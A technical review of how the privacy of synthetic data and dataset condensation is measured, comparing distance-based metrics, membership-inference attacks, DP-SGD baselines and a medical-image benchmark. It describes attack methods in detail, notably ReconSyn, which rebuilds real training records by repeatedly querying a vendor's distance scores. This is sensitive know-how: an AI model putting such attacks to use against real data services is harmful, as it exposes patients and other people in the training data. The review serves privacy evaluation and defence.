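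The entries that did compare real slices with synthetic ones are more informative. The organisers measured the distance from each real slice to its five nearest synthetic slices, using the features of a network trained on photographs, and fed the results to a classifier. The classifier failed, which could mean that the GAN does not copy its training data or that the feature network barely captures an individual patient's anatomy. None of the teams trained shadow copies of the GAN. In Subtask 3 of the same contest, a nearest-neighbour attack reached an AUC of 0.68 against a different GAN trained on scans from the same group, so such attacks can work on these images.

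Andrei and colleagues offer both readings, and the results do not show which is correct. Even these tools would probably have detected copying on the scale that Dar and colleagues found in diffusion models, but not a handful of exposed patients, because κ averages over all 2,140 slices.

An accuracy of 46.1% on this many slices would be about 3.6 standard deviations below chance if the slices were independent. Slices from the same patient are not independent, so the result may still be luck. But an attack that is reliably wrong reveals information, because the attacker can reverse its answers. *CoRTeC* (2026), which presents a differentially private method for releasing tables, accounts for this by defining the attack advantage as $2\,|\text{AUC} - 0.5|$. In its tests, the real training records were slightly farther from the synthetic records than held-out records were.

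### Checking that the attack can find a leak

A positive control helps show whether an attack failed because the release is safe or because the attack is poor. The evaluator builds a release that is known to leak and runs the same attack on it. In *CoRTeC*, the control uses 900 real training rows presented as synthetic. If the attack misses the leak in the control, its failure on the actual release is not evidence that the release is safe.

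Scassola and colleagues use a graded control. They build mock releases in which a share $p$ of the records come straight from the training set and the rest are new real records. An ideal attacker recognises the share $p$ of members who appear in the release and has to guess about the others, so the best possible AUC is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}.$$

If 10% of the training records are in the release, a good attack should score about 0.55. The proposed attack follows this relationship closely. With a graded control, an evaluator can therefore see whether an attack works at all and how much copying it would miss.

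An attack that passes this control by finding verbatim copies can still miss subtler leaks, because verbatim copies are the easiest to find. The evaluator also needs separate records for fitting the attack, setting its threshold and scoring it, as *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) recommends. Otherwise, a development score such as 0.91 can result from reusing records. Even with separate records, a result near chance applies only to the attacks and people tested.

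### Distance to the closest record

Shadow-model attacks are expensive, so researchers and vendors often measure distances instead. The distance to closest record (DCR) of a synthetic record $s$ is its distance to the nearest record $x$ in the training set $D$:

$$\text{DCR}(s) = \min_{x \in D} d(s, x)$$

For categorical columns, $d$ is usually the number of columns that differ, and for numerical columns it is usually the straight-line distance. Evaluators often also report the identical match share, which is the proportion of synthetic records that exactly equal a training record. Another common score is the nearest neighbour distance ratio, which divides the distance to the closest real record by the distance to the second closest and is meant to give isolated people more weight.

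In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) examined twelve companies that sell synthetic data and found that seven used DCR. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) notes that the developers of Avatar, a method that has been used for patient records, presented DCR and the ratio as evidence of its privacy. Researchers still score new generators this way, for example in *Creation begins with understanding* (2026).

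A distance means little without a reference. A small one suggests copying, but the largest distances often belong to the worst generators, whose records resemble nobody. Platzer and Reutterer (2021) proposed a remedy in *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data*:

1. Split the real records at random into two equal halves, and train the generator on one of them.
2. For each synthetic record, find the nearest record in the training half and the nearest in the holdout half.
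3. Report the share of synthetic records that are closer to the training half, dividing ties equally.

A generator that has learned only general patterns should not favour the half it was trained on, so the share should be close to 50%. An uneven split changes the expected share. For example, it is 90% when the training part contains 90% of the records. *Creation begins with understanding* subtracts this baseline before reporting the score.

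The case for this test is mostly practical. It needs one synthetic set and a holdout, but no knowledge of the generator. Scassola and colleagues timed their version at under 0.2 seconds, while a single shadow-model attack required 1,200 generator training runs.

The test can also detect real problems. Platzer and Reutterer tried seven generators on four datasets. Six generators had shares between 49.5% and 52.4%, while synthpop, a widely used statistical package, had shares of 58% to 60%. They also disguised real records by replacing 30% of the values with other people's, and 76% to 98% of these records were still closer to the training half. This is good evidence against swapping values as a privacy method. Platzer worked for MOSTLY AI, whose own generator was one of the six that passed.

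### Releases that passed the distance test and still leaked

Yao and colleagues tested whether a good distance score means attacks fail. They used three older generators: IndHist, which samples each column independently; BayNet, a Bayesian network; and CTGAN. They trained each on Adult, on marketing data from a Portuguese bank, and on UK census records. A synthetic set passed the DCR test if its 5th-percentile distance to the training data was at least as large as that of a real holdout set. A stricter test also required it to pass on the distance ratio and the identical match share.

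In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic set passed both tests. In the other two, 12% of BayNet's census sets and 0.4% of its bank sets failed the stricter test. Yet in most combinations the shadow-model attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a substantial share of the 100 unusual records it targeted, and it exceeded 0.8 for some. On the census data, the attack did just as well against the sets that passed as against all the sets.

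Targeting unusual records might have exaggerated the problem, so Yao and colleagues then attacked all 1,000 training records for BayNet on Adult. The attack's AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 records and at least 0.8 for 54, even though every synthetic dataset had passed the privacy test. Varying the test's percentile from 0 to 10 made no difference.

They also tested average distance as a graded measure of privacy. For BayNet on Adult, it had no visible relationship with the AUC. For two diffusion models, they compared the average distance of ten synthetic sets from each with the attacks' TPR at an FPR of zero. If greater distance meant more privacy, the correlation would be strongly negative. It was 0.47 and 0.11 for two attacks on one model, and 0.10 and −0.03 for the same attacks on the other. The 0.47 is in the wrong direction, and with only ten sets it could easily be chance. All twenty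 sets had passed the DCR test, although an attacker with access to the first model found more than 20% of members in every set without a false alarm.

The distance test fails most clearly on the CTGAN record with an AUC of 0.94, the only one in Adult whose country of birth was "Holland-Netherlands". When the record was in the training data, 92% of the synthetic sets contained that value, and when it was not, none did. Anyone who knew that only this person could have supplied the value could search the release for it and, starting from even odds, correctly tell whether the record was in the training data 96% of the time. The distance test misses this because country is one of fifteen columns, and the synthetic records with that value differed so much in the other columns that they were not the closest to the real record.

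### Why one distance test passes what another flags

Scassola and colleagues also ran BayNet on Adult with 1,000 training records, and their version of DCR did flag it, with a score of 76%. The results probably differ because the two versions compare different distances. Yao and colleagues compared how far synthetic records and real holdout records were from the training data. A generator that blurs everything slightly will pass this test, because its records are far from all real people, including those it has partly memorised. Scassola and colleagues, like Platzer and Reutterer, measured how far training and holdout records were from the same synthetic set, so blurring affects both distances alike.

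In Platzer and Reutterer's results for a table of credit card customers, synthpop's records differed from their nearest training record in 8.97 columns on average, while real holdout records differed in 8.66. The synthetic data look safe by that comparison, but 59.7% of the synthetic records were closer to the training half than to the holdout half. An evaluator who uses a distance score should therefore use the share of synthetic records closer to the training data, not the average distance.

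Even this kind of comparison is not sensitive. Scassola and colleagues' version found a risk in only 3 of 33 combinations of generator and dataset, while their own attack found a risk in 24. Some of the DCR scores are also hard to explain. A release without leakage should score near 50%, but one diffusion model scored 0.5%, so something besides leakage, perhaps the handling of ties, affects the scores in that version.

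The share is also an average, so, like a dataset-wide attack score, it can hide leaks that affect only a few records. If ten records in a release of 10,000 are copies of real patients, the share rises from 50% to 50.05%. In an extreme example, Ganev and De Cristofaro built a synthetic set from slightly shifted copies of every outlier in the training data and a great many copies of one ordinary point. The set passed the percentile tests on DCR and the distance ratio, as well as the test for identical matches.

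Distance scores are also hard to compare across datasets. Zuo and colleagues found that theirs depended more on the dataset than on the generator and did not improve consistently as ε fell. On their largest table, a score based on distance to closest record (DCR), where 1 is best, was 0.50 for a GAN with ε = 1 and 0.65 for a diffusion model with no privacy protection. The generator in *TabKDE* (2026) learns the distribution of these distances and imitates it, so a good DCR score is weak evidence that its output is private.

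### Scores and filters that leak

A distance score is computed from real records, so publishing it leaks information about them. Many vendors let customers generate unlimited synthetic sets and report the scores for each. Ganev and De Cristofaro showed that this access is enough for a perfect membership attack. The attacker submits a synthetic set and notes how many of its records match a training record, then adds the target's record and submits the set again. If the count rises, the target was in the training data. On an outlier in a small version of the Adult dataset, the attack took two queries and under a second. Existing attacks took an hour or more, and their AUCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.95.

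Their second attack, ReconSyn, rebuilds records that the attacker has never seen. The attacker first draws synthetic records from sparse regions of the data and asks how far each one is from its nearest real record. If the vendor reports only a summary of the distances, the attacker can submit the record with a hundred copies of another record whose distance is already known, and work out the unknown distance. The attacker then takes a record close to a real one and changes it column by column, keeping the changes that reduce the distance, until the distance is zero. Across several datasets and five generators, ReconSyn recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers in the training data.

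Training the generator with differential privacy does not prevent this, because the scores are computed from the real records without noise. Adding noise to the scores would help, but every new synthetic set would then use up some of the privacy budget, so vendors could no longer offer unlimited sets.

Removing synthetic records that match real ones can leak information about the training data, even though it sounds safer than leaving them in. Platzer and Reutterer warn that if a very large synthetic sample lacks a record that should appear by chance, that record must have been in the training data. Ganev and De Cristofaro demonstrated this in two dimensions. They drew 100,000 synthetic sets from the true distribution, without training any generator, and deleted the points that were too close to training records. This left holes among the remaining points, and each isolated hole marked a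 real outlier.

The holes are hard to find in data with many columns unless the attacker already has a particular person in mind. The filter that Thalhammer and colleagues applied to their chest CT slices is a mild case, because 38,000 slices described by 512 numbers each are too sparse to reveal a hole. The risk would be greater if the team let outsiders draw unlimited filtered samples. For the same reason, a hospital that publishes one file with a single pass mark reveals much less than a vendor whose customers can query the scores thousands of times.

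### Cheaper attacks

The best argument for distance scores is that shadow models are often impractical. Pathak and colleagues give the example of an organisation with billions of records that releases a new synthetic set every week, and cannot train hundreds of extra generators each time. Their own fast nearest-record attack is one response. The *ReMIA* method of Scassola and colleagues is another, and it needs only two generators:

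1. Split the real records into two groups of equal size, optionally with a third group that both generators will share.
2. Train one generator on each group, and draw a synthetic set from each.
3. Train a neural network to tell the two synthetic sets apart, and continue until it has almost memorised them.
4. Give the network the real records and see whether it can tell which group each came from.

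If the generators learned only general patterns, the two synthetic sets contain no clue to where a real person's record went, and the AUC is about 0.5. The table compares this score with the alternatives on the Adult dataset. All scores are percentages, and 50 is chance. The DCR score is a share, and the others are AUCs.

| Generator | DCR | ReMIA | Shadow-model attack, typical record | Shadow-model attack, isolated record |
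|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayNet | 76.4 | 79.4 | 82.0 | 82.8 |
| synthpop | 56.6 | 67.4 | 66.9 | 79.0 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1,000 | 34.0 | 60.7 | 66.0 | 80.3 |
| CTGAN | 12.5 | 53.3 | 54.2 | 59.2 |

PrivBayes is a differentially private version of BayNet, but this test ran it with almost no noise. PrivBayes would pass a DCR check at that setting, while ReMIA detects the leak and adds a few seconds to the time needed to train the generators. Scassola and colleagues work for Aindo, which sells a generator and included it in the comparison, so an independent test would be useful.

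ReMIA has two important limits. It tests a pair of generators trained for the purpose, so its score describes the training method and not the particular file an organisation is about to publish. It also scores records in bulk. Across all the generators and datasets, its rank correlation with the shadow-model attack was 0.64 for a typical record but only 0.17 for the most isolated one, and the attack on the isolated record scored 16 points higher on average. ReMIA is a much better quick check than DCR, but it can still give a low score to a generator that exposes the most unusual person in the data.

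## What goes wrong when only one side is reported?

Most papers on differentially private image generators run no attack and rely on ε alone as evidence of privacy. Gong and colleagues tabulated the measurements in 13 such papers. All 13 reported downstream accuracy, 11 reported FID and two reported the Inception Score. The PrivImage paper ran a membership attack, and the PE paper checked for copies by measuring the distance from its synthetic images to their nearest private images. The other 11 ran no privacy test.

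A reader can still learn something about both sides from these papers, because ε limits every attacker if the proof and the code are right. Comparing the papers is harder because their values of ε run from 0.1 to 85, and the PDP-Diffusion paper reported only ε = 10. The same ε also does not always mean the same protection, since three of the 12 methods in the benchmark define it by replacing one image, while most of the others define it by adding or removing one.

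A privacy proof can also be wrong. The thirteenth paper introduced DP-Promise and reported accuracy, FID and Inception Score for ε between 1 and 10. Gong and colleagues argue that DP-Promise does not strictly satisfy differential privacy, and they left it out of their tests. If they are right, readers can't rely on the paper's ε values and have only its quality scores.

Medical papers have a larger gap, because few of them offer a guarantee. In *A Scoping Review of Privacy and Utility Metrics in Medical Synthetic Data*, Kaabachi, Despraz and colleagues examined 73 studies published between 2018 and July 2024, all on tables or patient histories. Seventy evaluated usefulness. Sixty-seven gave private data sharing as a purpose, but only 31 of those evaluated privacy, mostly by measuring similarity to the real records. Eight of the 73 used a differentially private generator. Even if all eight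 were among the 36 that didn't evaluate privacy, the other 28 proposed synthetic data as a privacy measure without a test or a guarantee.

A study that reports only usefulness can show that a classifier trained on the synthetic records works, but not whether the generator copied patients' records. Omitting usefulness is harder to spot, because a low attack score looks like a finding by itself. The best-documented case is a dispute over dataset condensation, which shrinks a training set to a few synthetic images per class.

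### "Privacy for free"

Researchers developed condensation to speed up training. *Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022) claimed that it also protects the people in the data as a by-product, and won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The paper focused on distribution matching, a method that passes real and synthetic images through many randomly initialised networks and adjusts the synthetic ones until the average features agree. One image among thousands barely changes an average, so its presence should be hard to detect.

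Condensation starts from either random noise or a sample of the real images. Dong and colleagues reported that real starting images remain exposed, and they based their privacy claim on starting from noise. They condensed half of CIFAR-10 to 1% of its size, trained a small network on the result and attacked the network. The attack advantage was 1.06%, plus or minus 1.20 points, compared with 92.8% for a network trained on an equally large random sample of real images.

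The two figures come from different tests. For the noise-started set, the attacker had to tell members of the whole private half from non-members. For the random sample, the attacker had to tell the images used to train the network from an equal number of private images not used in training. Dong and colleagues mentioned that they had varied the setting "a little bit", but the second task is far easier.

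Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022), in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, ran the random-sample baseline through the first test and got an advantage of 1.6%. An example shows how 92.8% can fall to about that level. Suppose 25,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images are private and the network trains on 500 of them. The other 24,500 had no influence on the network, so no attack on it can tell them from non-members. If the advantage is 92.8% on the 500, which are 2% of the members, and zero on the rest, the overall advantage is 0.02 × 92.8%, or about 1.9%.

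Condensation's 1.06% is therefore not significantly better than the baseline. The baseline trains on the images of 500 people and ignores everyone else, and those 500 are still almost fully exposed after the correction. An average that makes this look almost perfectly private cannot show that condensation protects anyone.

Dong and colleagues ran one like-for-like comparison, between the random sample and condensation started from real images. Condensation leaked less than the random sample on CIFAR-10 (64.2% against 92.8%) but much more on FashionMNIST (83.7% against 21.0%).

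### The same attack score with accuracy beside it

Carlini and colleagues then trained the same small network directly on the private images with DP-SGD, once at ε = 8 and once with almost no noise.

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Formal guarantee | Attack advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% of real images | not given | none | 1.6% |
| Condensation, started from noise | 59% | none | 1.06% ± 1.2 |
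| DP-SGD | 61% | ε = 8 | 2.8% ± 0.8 |
| DP-SGD, almost no noise | 77% | none of any use (ε above 5,000) | 3.0% ± 1.0 |

The four scores in the last column lie within two points of one another, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the differences between condensation and DP-SGD to measurement error. A reader who saw only that column would still choose condensation. The attack detects almost no leakage even in the last row, where the privacy guarantee is meaningless, so it is not sensitive enough to rank these methods. Accuracy does distinguish them, since condensation scores 18 points below the DP-SGD model with almost no noise. The best classifiers trained without privacy exceed 96%, so condensation gave up at least 37 points of accuracy for whatever protection it provided.

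A classifier that has learned little from its training data can reveal little about it, so at 59%, a low attack score is roughly what one would expect whether or not the method protects anybody.

The critique overreaches in places. Carlini and colleagues say that DP-SGD beats condensation on every dimension, although condensation has the lowest attack figure of the methods they compare directly. They also list two earlier DP-SGD results at ε = 2, with accuracies of 64% and 66%, and report an attack advantage below 0.8% for both. But they describe no attack on those models, and the guarantee alone only caps the advantage at $(e^{2}-1)/(e^{2}+1)$, or about 76%. Their argument holds without the 0.8% figure, because both models were more accurate than condensation and had a privacy proof.

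A defender of condensation could also object that DP-SGD produces one classifier, while condensation produces data that other people can train on, which matters to a hospital whose partners want to choose their own models. But the attacks in the dispute queried only a classifier trained on the condensed images, so they did little to test the risk of publishing the images themselves.

### Why an empirical ε of 2.30 was not a guarantee

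Dong and colleagues also compared condensation with differentially private generators on FashionMNIST. Classifiers trained on condensed images reached 80.6% to 86.1% accuracy, depending on the size of the set. Those trained on output from two private generators, GS-WGAN and DP-MERF, reached 50% to 60% at ε = 2 or 10, and the published figure for a third, DP-Sinkhorn, was 70.9% at ε = 10. Condensation had no ε, so the paper assigned it an "empirical" ε of 2.30. With that value, condensation looked more accurate than the generators and about as private as the strictest of them.

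The empirical ε of 2.30 came from running LiRA and taking $\ln(\text{TPR}/\text{FPR})$ at one threshold. This method can at best give a lower bound on the true ε, not a guarantee. Dong and colleagues acknowledged that an empirical ε is not equivalent to a proven one, but compared the two anyway because they were considering only membership attacks.

The value 2.30 was also not a sound lower bound, because it had no confidence interval. The FashionMNIST test had 30,000 members and 30,000 non-members. An attack that flags ten members and one non-member has a ratio of true to false positives of ten, and $\ln 10$ is 2.30. One more false positive would lower the value to 1.6.

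The 2.30 was also an average over all the images tested, so a few images could be more exposed than it suggests. Carlini and colleagues point out that an empirical ε of 0.2 can arise if an attacker is certain about an identifiable 10% of the people and guesses at random about everyone else, which gives a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 45%.

Differential privacy has to hold for every pair of datasets that differ in one record, so Carlini and colleagues built a pair on which condensation was likely to fail. They cut one CIFAR-10 class down to one image in the first dataset and two in the second. They condensed each dataset many times, starting from noise as Dong and colleagues recommended, and trained classifiers on the results. An attacker who queried the classifiers with the extra image could tell every time which dataset they came from.

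Under a small ε, the two cases would have been hard to tell apart, so this version of condensation has no useful privacy guarantee. The result applies less to ordinary data, where a class has thousands of images and each contributes little. The situation is closer to that of a hospital dataset with one or two patients who have a rare disease, because condensation would build the images for that disease from those patients alone.

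### What the proof covered

*Privacy for Free* also contained a theoretical argument that removing one of $n$ real images changes a classifier trained on $m$ condensed ones by an amount of order $m/n$. The proof applies to distribution matching with linear networks. In that case, the method turns each starting image $s'_i$ into

$$s_i = s'_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} s'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} x_j,$$

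where the $x_j$ are the real images. In other words, it shifts the whole starting set until its average equals the average real image, and changes nothing else. If the starting images are a large random sample of real ones, the two averages nearly cancel and the real images come out almost untouched. If they are noise, the result is noise centred on the average image.

Dong and colleagues report that a classifier trained on such shifted noise reached about 27% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%. The 59% came from networks with non-linear layers. They offered experiments and a partial analysis to suggest that the privacy argument also applies to these networks, but the proof covers only the 27% version, which is too inaccurate to be useful. Quoting that version's privacy beside the other's accuracy is a subtle form of one-sided reporting.

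Carlini and colleagues found a second flaw in the argument. The argument relies on the assumption that training picks a classifier with probability proportional to $e^{-\text{total loss}}$. When the loss is bounded, this is the exponential mechanism, a standard differentially private procedure. The argument therefore assumes the privacy it was meant to derive. Carlini and colleagues also consider the assumption unrealistic.

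### What later tests of condensation found

Dong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In the most careful retest, *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, Zhao and Zhang (2025) planted 500 mislabelled canaries in CIFAR-10, trained 32 shadow models per method and ran LiRA on the final classifier. They also used much larger condensed sets, of 10,000 images, to raise accuracy. Besides distribution matching, the table shows trajectory matching, which adjusts synthetic images until a network trained on them follows the same path as one trained on real images.

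| Method | Starting images | Accuracy | Canaries found at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | private | 84.3% | 18.0% |
| Distribution matching | noise | 72.5% | 0.24% |
| Trajectory matching | private | 81.8% | 1.51% |
| Trajectory matching | from another collection | 80.4% | 0.18% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | – | 83.3% | 0.40% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | – | 90.4% | 9.31% |

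Dong and colleagues were right that the starting images matter. When distribution matching started from private images, about a fifth of the canaries were among them. LiRA identified 88.9% of those and only 0.16% of the remaining canaries. When distribution matching started from noise, LiRA did little better than chance even on these worst-case records, which is stronger evidence than anything in the 2022 paper, but accuracy fell by 12 points. Distribution matching could therefore be accurate or hard to attack, depending on how it started, while DP-SGD was hard to attack and reached 83.3% accuracy.

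The third row shows that attacking only the classifier can miss a privacy leak. The LiRA attack detected few canaries after trajectory matching from private images, but Zhao and Zhang could see by eye that many of the synthetic images were nearly identical to the private ones. Publishing that set would have exposed private photographs.

In *Turning Black Box into White Box*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead had the attacker train a new network on the published set and use the outputs of every layer to judge membership. On CIFAR-10, the attack grew stronger as the condensed data improved. Its AUC was 0.77 for one of the weakest sets, which gave 54.6% accuracy, and 0.98 for one of the best, which gave 83.2%.

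These scores are far higher than those Zhao and Zhang found for similar methods, and the attack's training data may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues describe its "member" examples as images from the fifth of CIFAR-10 that they left out of the condensation. They used a separate photo collection as auxiliary data, so the attack may have partly learned to tell the two collections apart. The trend with accuracy is still plausible, because a set that reproduces a network's training more faithfully must contain more information about what the network learned.

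Average leakage scores remain common. *Democratising Clinical AI through Dataset Condensation for Classical Clinical Models* (2026) measures leakage by AUC and by the largest gap between the true and false positive rates, and treats values near chance as a sign of limited leakage. Other researchers have added noise to the condensation process, which gives a real privacy guarantee.

### Comparing at equal accuracy

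A new method should face a strong baseline at the same accuracy, because any method can lower its attack score by learning less. DP-SGD suits this purpose because its noise level works as a dial:

1. Measure the new method's accuracy.
2. Adjust the noise in the baseline until its accuracy matches.
3. Run the same attack on both, with the same canaries.
4. Compare the attack scores.

Zhao and Zhang fine-tuned a diffusion model on private images, used it to make altered versions of them, and trained a classifier on those. The classifier reached 82.6% accuracy, and LiRA found 12.65% of the canaries. With DP-SGD, at almost the same accuracy, LiRA found only 0.40%. DP-SGD also took less than half the time of ordinary training, while the diffusion method took 385 times as long. Reported without this comparison, 12.65% could look tolerable, since LiRA found 100% of the canaries in an unprotected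 classifier.

Methods have to be compared at nearly equal accuracy. Trajectory matching started from another collection leaked slightly less than DP-SGD (0.18% against 0.40%) but was three points less accurate. Zhao and Zhang conclude that no method they tested offers a better trade-off than DP-SGD. For this pair, the conclusion would be firmer if the DP-SGD model had been tuned to the same 80.4% accuracy.

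When both methods have a formal guarantee, researchers can fix ε instead and compare accuracy. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025) note that it is unclear whether 90% accuracy at ε = 1 is better or worse than 95% at ε = 2. They propose that everyone report results at ε of 1, 3, 5 and 8, and have set up a public leaderboard. Entries also need to state which public images the model was pretrained on, since pretraining can raise accuracy dramatically. They need to state how ε was calculated too, since a tighter calculation can make the same training look more private.

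The private baselines are much stronger than those of 2022. In the benchmark by Gong and colleagues, PrivImage reaches 74.5% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, while the condensation method that had no guarantee reached 59%. DP-FETA reaches 87.3% on FashionMNIST at ε = 10, while the private generators in the 2022 paper reached 50% to 71%. Some of the gain comes from stronger classifiers and larger synthetic sets, and PrivImage also pretrains on public images. But both methods release data, so the objection that DP-SGD yields only a classifier doesn't apply to them, and a condensation method without a guarantee now has to beat them.

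Strong results on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to hospitals, because its pictures of everyday objects resemble the public photographs used for pretraining and medical scans do not. Mokhtari and colleagues therefore recommend testing on chest X-rays and retinal photographs as well. They also suggest a baseline in which a large public model classifies the test images directly, without using any private data. This baseline has an ε of zero, and a private method that relies on unlimited public data but scores below it has gained nothing from the patients' records.

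## What do studies that report both sides find?

The broadest comparison on images is the benchmark by Chung and colleagues, which evaluates nine generators with the same classifier and the same attacks. They used small subsets of three collections, with 2,000 CelebA photographs of 250 people, 924 skin-lesion images from Fitzpatrick17k, and 2,000 CheXpert chest X-rays. A quarter of the X-rays were normal, and the rest showed an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or pneumonia. They trained each generator on half of the images, kept the other half as non-members, and then swapped the halves.

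Six of the generators have no special privacy protection: a GAN adapted from a model of faces, a diffusion model trained from scratch, distribution-matching condensation, a variational autoencoder (VAE), LoRA and Textual Inversion. A VAE compresses images into a few numbers and learns to decode them. LoRA and Textual Inversion adapt Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model. LoRA trains a small set of added weights, while Textual Inversion leaves the model unchanged and learns a new "word" that stands for the private images.

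The other three are meant to protect privacy. SMP-LoRA trains LoRA against a simulated membership attacker. DP-LDM fine-tunes part of Stable Diffusion with DP-SGD, and DP-Sinkhorn trains a smaller generator with differential privacy.

For most generators, the team made three synthetic images per real one, then used them to train a ResNet-18, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet. They attacked the images by measuring how similar a real image is to its nearest synthetic ones, and attacked the classifier by measuring its loss. The score is the share of members found at a false positive rate of 1%, so random guessing would score 1%.

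The table gives the results for the X-rays, where the differences are largest. Usefulness is the AUC of the diagnostic classifier on real scans (0.5 is chance). Each range covers the settings the team tried, usually five per method.

| Training data for the classifier | Usefulness | Members found from the images | Members found from the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images, no privacy | 0.692 | 100% | 76.6% |
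| Real images, DP-SGD (ε = 10 to 1,000) | 0.529–0.605 | – | 2.0–6.0% |
| GAN | 0.668–0.677 | 2.4–5.3% | 16.6–35.3% |
| VAE | 0.676–0.683 | 2.9–3.6% | 50.6–68.8% |
| Diffusion from scratch | 0.662–0.676 | 2.6–3.1% | 8.8–45.6% |
| Condensation | 0.679–0.686 | 9.1–71.0% | 43.1–83.1% |
| LoRA | 0.677–0.690 | 4.0–24.0% | 40.6–70.3% |
| Textual Inversion | 0.690–0.696 | 5.1–6.4% | 12.5–30.3% |
| SMP-LoRA | 0.718–0.751 | 69.0–94.2% | 30.6–53.1% |
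| DP-LDM | 0.677–0.679 | 3.5–11.1% | 25.3–55.0% |
| DP-Sinkhorn | 0.625–0.653 | 2.4–2.9% | 2.2–5.0% |

The six unprotected generators seem about equally useful, but the loss attack found between 9% and 83% of members, depending on the generator. SMP-LoRA is the most useful method and even beats real images, but its images expose most of the people whose X-rays it was trained on. Although Chung and colleagues single it out for balancing privacy and usefulness well, its images leaked far more on these X-rays than those of plain LoRA, the method it was designed to protect.

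### Publishing the images or the classifier

Chung and colleagues conclude that whether it is safer to release synthetic images or a classifier trained on them depends on the dataset. On CelebA, the attack on one set of LoRA images found 8.7% of members, while the attack on the classifier trained on them found 1.2%. On CheXpert, the corresponding figures for LoRA were 15.3% and 40.6%. Of the 45 combinations of generator and setting tested on each dataset, the classifier leaked less than the images in 34 on CelebA and 32 on the skin lesions, but in only six on the X-rays. They suggest that this is because faces are distinctive, so a close synthetic match reveals a member, whereas chest X-rays all look much alike.

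That explains why the similarity attack is weak on X-rays, but it does not make the X-ray images safer to publish. Anyone with the labelled synthetic scans can train a ResNet-18 on them, as the team did, and run the loss attack on the result. The LoRA images therefore expose at least roughly 40.6% of members. A hospital whose partners need only predictions should publish the classifier, and nothing in the benchmark supports publishing the images instead.

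### Gaps that are too small to rank methods

In this benchmark, more useful data sometimes leaked less. On CelebA, the classifier trained on LoRA images had a higher F1 score than the one trained on GAN images (0.862 vs. 0.816) and exposed a smaller share of members (1.2% vs. 1.4%). Chung and colleagues suggest that some advanced generators may be inherently more robust to attacks on the classifier.

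LoRA is more useful than the GAN, since even its worst setting (0.853) beats the GAN's best (0.830). The difference in leakage is small enough to be chance. Half of the CelebA subset is 1,000 images, so the two leakage rates amount to at most 12 and 14 members per half. Guessing would find 10, and such counts vary by three or four by chance. Both attacks essentially failed, so they can't show which generator is more private.

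Tuning makes the comparison even less reliable. The team tried five settings for each generator and chose the one with the best trade-off on the same images they used to report the results. On the classifier attack, the five settings gave 11.7%, 6.8%, 1.2%, 1.6% and 1.2% for LoRA, and 1.4%, 7.8%, 11.3%, 8.5% and 4.2% for the GAN. The averages are 4.5% and 6.6%, several times the figures in the comparison. Picking the lowest of several noisy measurements makes a method look more private than it is, just as picking the best epoch on the test set makes synthetic data look more useful than it is.

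The measurements are very noisy. The 11.7% for LoRA is an average over the two halves of the data with a spread of 10.9 points, so one half must have given about 4% or less and the other about 19% or more. On the skin lesions, a classifier trained on real images with DP-SGD at ε = 10 exposed 5.6% of members, the same share as one trained without differential privacy. The paper also reports AUCs for the attacks, but many of the averages for CelebA and the skin lesions are identical to three decimal places. That is very unlikely for two different datasets, so the shares of members found are a safer guide.

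There are still good reasons to expect that synthetic images can be useful without leaking much about individuals. A classifier relies on features that images in a class share, not on the details that let an attacker distinguish one image from the others. Stable Diffusion could also produce faces before it was trained on any private photograph, so LoRA has less to learn from each person. The trade-off reappears when a generator learns more from the private images. On the X-rays, raising LoRA's capacity from its lowest to its highest setting increased the share of members identified from the images from 4.0% to 24.0%, but improved the diagnostic AUC only from 0.677 to 0.690.

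### Synthetic data against DP-SGD

The benchmark also compares classifiers trained on synthetic images with classifiers trained on real images using DP-SGD. Chung and colleagues conclude that the best synthetic data offer the better trade-off. Their main example is the skin lesions:

| Classifier trained on | Accuracy | Members found from the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Real images, no privacy | 73.4% | 5.6% |
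| Real images, DP-SGD, ε = 7,000 | 72.0% | 4.1% |
| Real images, DP-SGD, ε = 100 | 67.1% | 2.4% |
| LoRA images | 74.0% | 4.4% |
| SMP-LoRA images | 74.2% | 5.9% |
| DP-Sinkhorn images, ε = 500 | 56.7% | 1.7% |

The study describes both LoRA methods as significantly more private than the unprotected classifier, but SMP-LoRA's figure is higher than the unprotected classifier's. LoRA's is 1.2 points lower, which is about 11 of 924 images and within the spread between the two halves. Even without protection, the attack finds so few members that it is of little use for ranking the defences.

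The X-rays are a better test because the attack finds 76.6% of the members in an unprotected classifier. Textual Inversion matches the usefulness of real images and exposes 12.5% to 30.3% of members. At ε = 10, DP-SGD and DP-Sinkhorn each expose about 2%, but DP-SGD's classifiers are barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.529 against 0.649 for DP-Sinkhorn.

DP-Sinkhorn gives up more accuracy for its low leakage on the skin-lesion images. Its accuracy there is 56.7%, about halfway between the roughly 41% from always answering with the most common class and the 73.4% from real images. Chung and colleagues say that it consistently had the lowest attack success, and report 3.6% for the skin-lesion images. But the GAN, which has no privacy guarantee, scored between 2.8% and 3.2% on the same attack, with an accuracy of at least 66%. These attack scores are too close to separate the two methods,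 so DP-Sinkhorn's advantage is its guarantee, which is weak at ε = 500.

These results seem to contradict Zhao and Zhang, who found no method with a better trade-off than DP-SGD. Data size and the kind of attack probably explain the difference. Zhao and Zhang trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, while Chung and colleagues trained on about 1,000 or fewer, and DP-SGD's noise does much more damage when there are few images to average over. Zhao and Zhang also scored the attack on planted canaries, while the main attack scores here are averages over everyone.

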